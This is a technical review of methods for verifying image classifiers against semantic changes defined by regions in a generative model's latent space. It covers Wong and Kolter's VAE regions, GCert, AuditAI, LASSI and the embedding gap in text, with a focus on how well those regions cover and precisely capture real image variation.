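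Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

The result doesn't rule out finding useful directions in practice. A network's architecture and training may happen to favour some axes over others, and researchers have found directions for pose and expression in trained GANs. But someone has to supply labels or inspect the images to establish what a direction means. Earlier work used a StyleGAN to separate kinds of variation without labels, and Wong and Kolter remark that it isn't obvious what the resulting set captures.

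### Learning a region from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter use a different form of supervision: pairs of images x and x̃, where x̃ is a changed version of x and nobody has to name the change. Their generator g(z, x) redraws x according to a code z, and the region is a ball of codes. They define two properties that such a region should have.

A region has the necessary subset property, with error δ, if it contains an image that differs from x̃ by less than δ. Testing this means searching the ball for the best match:

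minimise d(g(z, x), x̃) over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε

where d is a distance such as the mean squared error. This is a measure of coverage. Like the recall measure of Katz and colleagues, it starts from a real image and looks for a generated one close to it.

The sufficient likelihood property requires the average likelihood of x̃, over codes drawn at random from the ball, to be at least some threshold. A region could have the necessary subset property for fog but contain a good picture of fog only in a corner so small that random draws almost never produce it. Training on random draws would then teach the classifier little about fog.

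Neither property ensures precision. A ball in pixel space that is large enough to contain every possible image has an approximation error of zero.

#### The theorem

Wong and Kolter prove that training a conditional VAE well gives both properties. For the necessary subset property, suppose that codes drawn from the encoder's distribution for a pair reproduce x̃ with an average squared error of E. Let Kᵢ be twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the prior in coordinate i, and let r be the radius of a ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. Then some code within a distance

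ε = Br + √(K₁ + … + Kₖ)

of the prior's centre, measured in units of the prior's standard deviations, gives an image with a squared error of at most E/(1 − α). The factor B approaches 1 as the divergences shrink.

The proof starts with the codes near the centre of the encoder's distribution, which have total probability 1 − α. At least one of them must have an error of at most E/(1 − α), because otherwise these codes alone would raise the average error above E. For example, if E is 2 and α is one half, some code in the inner half has an error of at most 4. The divergences then limit how far this code can lie from the centre of the prior, because they keep the encoder's mean within √(K₁ + … + Kₖ) of that centre and its standard deviations to at most B times those of the prior.

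A second theorem bounds the average error over random codes from the ball, which gives the sufficient likelihood property. This bound is much weaker because it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the divergences.

The theorems don't bound the error of the worst image in the region. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a spike of height a that falls to zero within 1/a² on either side. If a is 100, the spike is so narrow that its average over random codes is less than 0.01. A generator's error could have the same shape. Training would almost never sample the code that produces the bad image, but a sound verifier has to include it.

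#### Results on corrupted photographs

Wong and Kolter trained a conditional VAE on CIFAR-10 photographs with 12 kinds of severe corruption, including fog, snow and several types of blur. They set the region's radius to 28, the smallest at which the region contained the encoder's mean code for every validation pair. For test images, the best match in the region had a mean squared error of about 0.005, compared with 0.029 for an image drawn from it at random.

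The image furthest from the target had an error of 0.17. A region that correctly includes both fog and blur must contain images that look very different from any one blurred photograph, so this error isn't evidence of low precision.

In a test on handwritten digits, learned regions matched some changes better than others. For a combination of rotation, scaling and shifting, the best match found in the region had an error of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for a random draw from it. For independent noise in every pixel, the errors with a fully connected network were 0.25 and 0.32, so searching the region hardly helped. This network's code had 784 numbers, one for each pixel, so the poor match wasn't due to a short code. A pixel ball describes this kind of noise exactly and needs no training.

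For the photographs, the distance of a code from the centre depends on the kind of corruption. A ball of radius 5 contains all the examples of defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but it leaves out fog, frost and snow. The table gives accuracy under attack for balls of three sizes, which contain 25%, 50% and 75% of the corrupted images' codes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 2.7 | ε = 3.9 | ε = 10.2 |
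|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random images from the region | 94.5% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, within the region | 94.6% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Adversarial training within the region gave the best accuracy under attack at every radius, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the result at ε = 3.9 does not measure robustness to fog, because the ball of that radius contains none of the fog examples.

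The classifier trained on the corrupted images correctly classified 87.7% of corrupted test images but only 17.8% of images attacked at the largest radius. The attack may have found realistic mixtures of corruptions that the dataset lacks, or images that no real corruption would produce. Wong and Kolter judge the attacked images they display to be reasonable corruptions, which favours the first explanation, but they don't measure precision.

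They also certified classifiers with randomized smoothing by adding noise to the latent code. With the most noise, σ = 3.19, they certified 39.4% of test images at ε = 3.9 and none at ε = 10.2, the radius that covers three quarters of the corruptions. The number of samples partly explains the zero, because even if all 10,000 noisy copies of an image get the same class, the procedure can certify a radius of at most about 3.2σ, or 10.2. None of the classifiers had certificates at that radius.

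### Independence and continuity

GCert extracts directions from a generator and requires them to have two properties, independence and continuity. Independence means that moving along a direction changes only one property of the image. Continuity means that the image changes gradually, so that a segment contains all the intermediate images and no others.

To find independent directions, GCert uses the generator's Jacobian J(z), the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. For a small step Δz,

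G(z + Δz) − G(z) ≈ J(z)Δz

Many steps in latent space barely change the image. GCert therefore splits JᵀJ into a low-rank matrix, which contains the main effects, and a remainder that it treats as noise. A singular value decomposition of the low-rank matrix gives perpendicular directions, some of which change the image while the rest leave it almost unchanged.

The same calculation can limit a change to part of a picture. To open or close a person's eyes, GCert finds the directions that change the pixels around the eyes, then the directions that leave all the other pixels unchanged. Projecting the first set onto the second gives a direction that affects only the eyes.

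Perpendicular directions need not be semantically independent. The decomposition separates changes by their effects on pixels, but turning a head and moving a lamp alter the same parts of a face, so it can return a direction that mixes the two. The Jacobian also describes the generator only near one code, so a direction that changes only the eyes at first may change something else farther along.

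For continuity, GCert requires a constant C such that

(1/C) · ‖z − z′‖ ≤ d(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C · ‖z − z′‖

for all codes z and z′, where d measures how much the meaning of the image changes. The upper limit rules out sudden jumps. The lower limit requires every move to change the image, which conflicts with the existence of directions that leave it unchanged. It can hold only along the other directions.

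To make the generator smoother, GCert trains it further with an extra loss term. It picks two codes, z₀ and z₁, and a code z_λ that lies a fraction λ of the way between them. Apart from an apparent sign error in the printed formula, the term is

‖λG(z₁) + (1 − λ)G(z₀) − G(z_λ)‖

This loss term is smallest when the intermediate picture is the pixel-by-pixel average of the two endpoint pictures. For a turning head, that average shows both head positions overlaid, so the term can reduce precision. The generator's original loss has to counteract this by penalising unrealistic pictures.

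Continuity doesn't ensure that a segment shows the right change. For example, a face could turn continuously while its hair slowly gets lighter. The paper argues that a segment contains every changed image, but the argument covers only images that the generator can produce.

#### What the tests found

The paper tests the directions on simple geometric changes, using the smallest rectangle that encloses an object to measure its position, angle and size. Changing one of these properties didn't affect the other two. To test continuity, the researchers generated pairs of images that differed by a known amount, such as a 30-degree rotation, and checked points in between. In all 10,000 checks, the intermediate image differed from each end image by no more than the end images differed from each other. Geometric changes are the easiest to test because they have exact formulas. For changes to faces,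 the evidence consists of example pictures.

Across 10,000 sampled inputs, C ranged from 2 for handwritten digits to 5 for CIFAR-10. With C = 5, a latent step of a given length can change one image 25 times as much as another, so equal values of ε may not represent the same amount of visible change.

GCert also gave narrower pixel ranges than DeepG, an earlier method that calculates its ranges from the formula for a rotation. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the average width was 0.075 with GCert and 0.120 with DeepG. The paper attributes this to greater precision. But DeepG's ranges include every true rotation, while GCert's include only those its generator produces, so GCert's ranges would also be narrower if the generator missed some rotations.

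Coverage also depends on the training data. In a further experiment, the researchers trained generators on pictures of a square with controlled geometric changes. The generators could produce only the kinds of change in the training data, and only up to the largest amount there, but they filled in missing intermediate values. Image resolution also seemed to matter, since the method found about 35 directions for face images of 256 by 256 pixels but only two to four for CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 images.

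### Distances from real images to a region

Hanspal and Lomuscio measure faithfulness in the latent space. To check a segment, they take real or rendered images at intermediate stages of a change, encode them and compute how far each code lies from the segment. They divide this distance by √m, where m is the number of coordinates in each code, so that distances are comparable across codes of different lengths.

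For traffic signs, clothing and furniture, most distances were low compared with those for an untrained latent space. They fell further when the training loss rewarded consistent round trips, and when a discriminator guided the path through codes that gave realistic images. Neither change notably affected the verification results.

A low distance can still be large compared with what a verifier can handle. If an intermediate image has a distance of 0.3, its code typically differs from the nearest point on the segment by 0.3 in each coordinate. A region that included this code would have to extend at least 0.3 to each side of the segment, 30 times the radius of the largest balls that Hanspal and Lomuscio could verify.

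This measure can also reveal a fault that a proof over the segment would miss. If the classifier's first layers handled intermediate views badly, the codes of those views would probably lie far from the segment.

When a change is assigned to a latent axis, Hanspal and Lomuscio check whether it affects only that coordinate. They take a batch of images in which one property varies, then divide the highest variance among the coordinates trained for other changes by the variance of the property's own coordinate. If the rotation coordinate has a variance of 0.8 and the highest among the others is 0.2, the ratio is 0.25. Lower is better, and a ratio of 1 means that another coordinate varies just as much. Ratios were low after training with labels and closer to 1 after training without them. The high ratios are only a baseline, since unlabelled training does not tie rotation to the coordinate being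 checked.

Proofs succeeded over much smaller intervals on the untrained coordinates than on the trained ones. Varying some untrained coordinates changed the object's class. A classifier should then change its answer, so a failed proof along such a coordinate doesn't necessarily indicate a fault.

### Why realistic images don't show coverage

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested whether people could tell AuditAI's generated chest X-rays from real ones. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw a real and a generated X-ray side by side for two seconds and then chose the more realistic one. They made 2,000 judgments for each radius. For radii up to ε = 1.0, the workers picked the real X-ray about half the time, which is no better than guessing. At ε = 4.0 and above, they picked it more than 70% of the time.

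Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that a specification sheet shouldn't include verified accuracy for radii at which the images look unrealistic. That rule would exclude the ε = 4.0 column in their own X-ray results. The workers' judgments are a weak test of medical realism, because the workers didn't need any training in radiology. A radiologist with more time might notice anatomical errors at a smaller radius.

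The existing pneumonia classifier that Bharadhwaj and colleagues ran on generated X-rays provides a second check. Its accuracy fell as the radius grew. Some images at larger radii may no longer show the condition they are supposed to show, or they may be unlike the X-rays the classifier was trained on, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. If the condition has disappeared, the specification requires the wrong answer, and part of AuditAI's verified error at those radii reflects the region's low precision.

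Both tests concern precision, and only for typical images, because Bharadhwaj and colleagues drew the codes at random. A verifier has to consider every code in the region, including rare ones that produce poor images.

Neither test measures how much of the real variation the region covers. A generator that produced the same perfect X-ray from every code would fool the workers half the time, and the outside classifier might label every copy correctly, but a proof over its latent space would cover only that one image. The tests would also miss less extreme failures. If the training data contained no X-rays of children, for example, every generated image could look real even though the region contained none of children. Finding that gap requires starting with real X-rays of children and searching the region for matches.

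### A test with known ground truth

Peychev and colleagues tested LASSI's coverage on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated scenes, because photographs of faces rarely show the same person with only one attribute changed. Each scene has six known properties, including the object's colour and the viewing angle. The task was to recognise the object's colour, and the fairness specification required the same answer from all 15 angles.

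They made the task harder by linking colour to angle in the training data. Half the colours appeared only at low-numbered angles and the other half only at high-numbered ones. A classifier could then use the angle to predict the colour, which would fail on test scenes without this link.

The latent region combined 49 directions, each the difference between the average code at a low angle and the average code at a high angle. Since these directions come from only 14 averages, they span at most 13 dimensions. That is still far more than the one dimension of a single segment, which should help coverage.

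| Result on 300 test scenes | Ordinary training | LASSI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 32.0% | 100% |
| Scenes with a certificate | 0% | 81.3% |
| Scenes with different answers at different true angles | 69.3% | 0.3% |

The 0.3% is one scene. LASSI certified none of its 15 views, so no certificate conflicted with the true images. Peychev and colleagues conclude from this that the certificates transfer to the ground truth.

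However, the test had little chance of finding a false certificate. A certificate can conflict with the true images only if the classifier's answers differ between angles, and with LASSI this happened for one scene. The ordinary classifier was inconsistent on about 208 scenes but had no certificates that could be wrong. A stronger test would use a classifier with many certificates and many inconsistent answers.

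Training on the latent region made the classifier consistent on real changes of angle, which suggests that the region captured much of the true variation. Peychev and colleagues caution that a region of face codes may leave out images that people consider similar, especially if the generator can't produce them.

### Newer generators and text

These tests used VAEs, GANs and normalizing flows, but the same measures apply to newer generators. For a diffusion autoencoder, one could search a region of semantic codes for the best match to a real image that shows the change. If the best match still has a large error, the model may store part of the change in the starting noise.

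A similar problem arises with text. A sentence classifier often takes an embedding, a vector that another network computes from the sentence, and a verifier can prove that the class stays constant in a region around it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between such a region and the meanings it should represent. Sentences are discrete, so almost all the vectors in a region correspond to no sentence, and a small region may contain no rewording of the original. A larger one may contain both "take this with food" and "don't take this with food". One can estimate coverage by embedding a set of paraphrases and counting how many fall inside the region, and get an indication of precision by counting how many sentences with a different meaning also fall inside.
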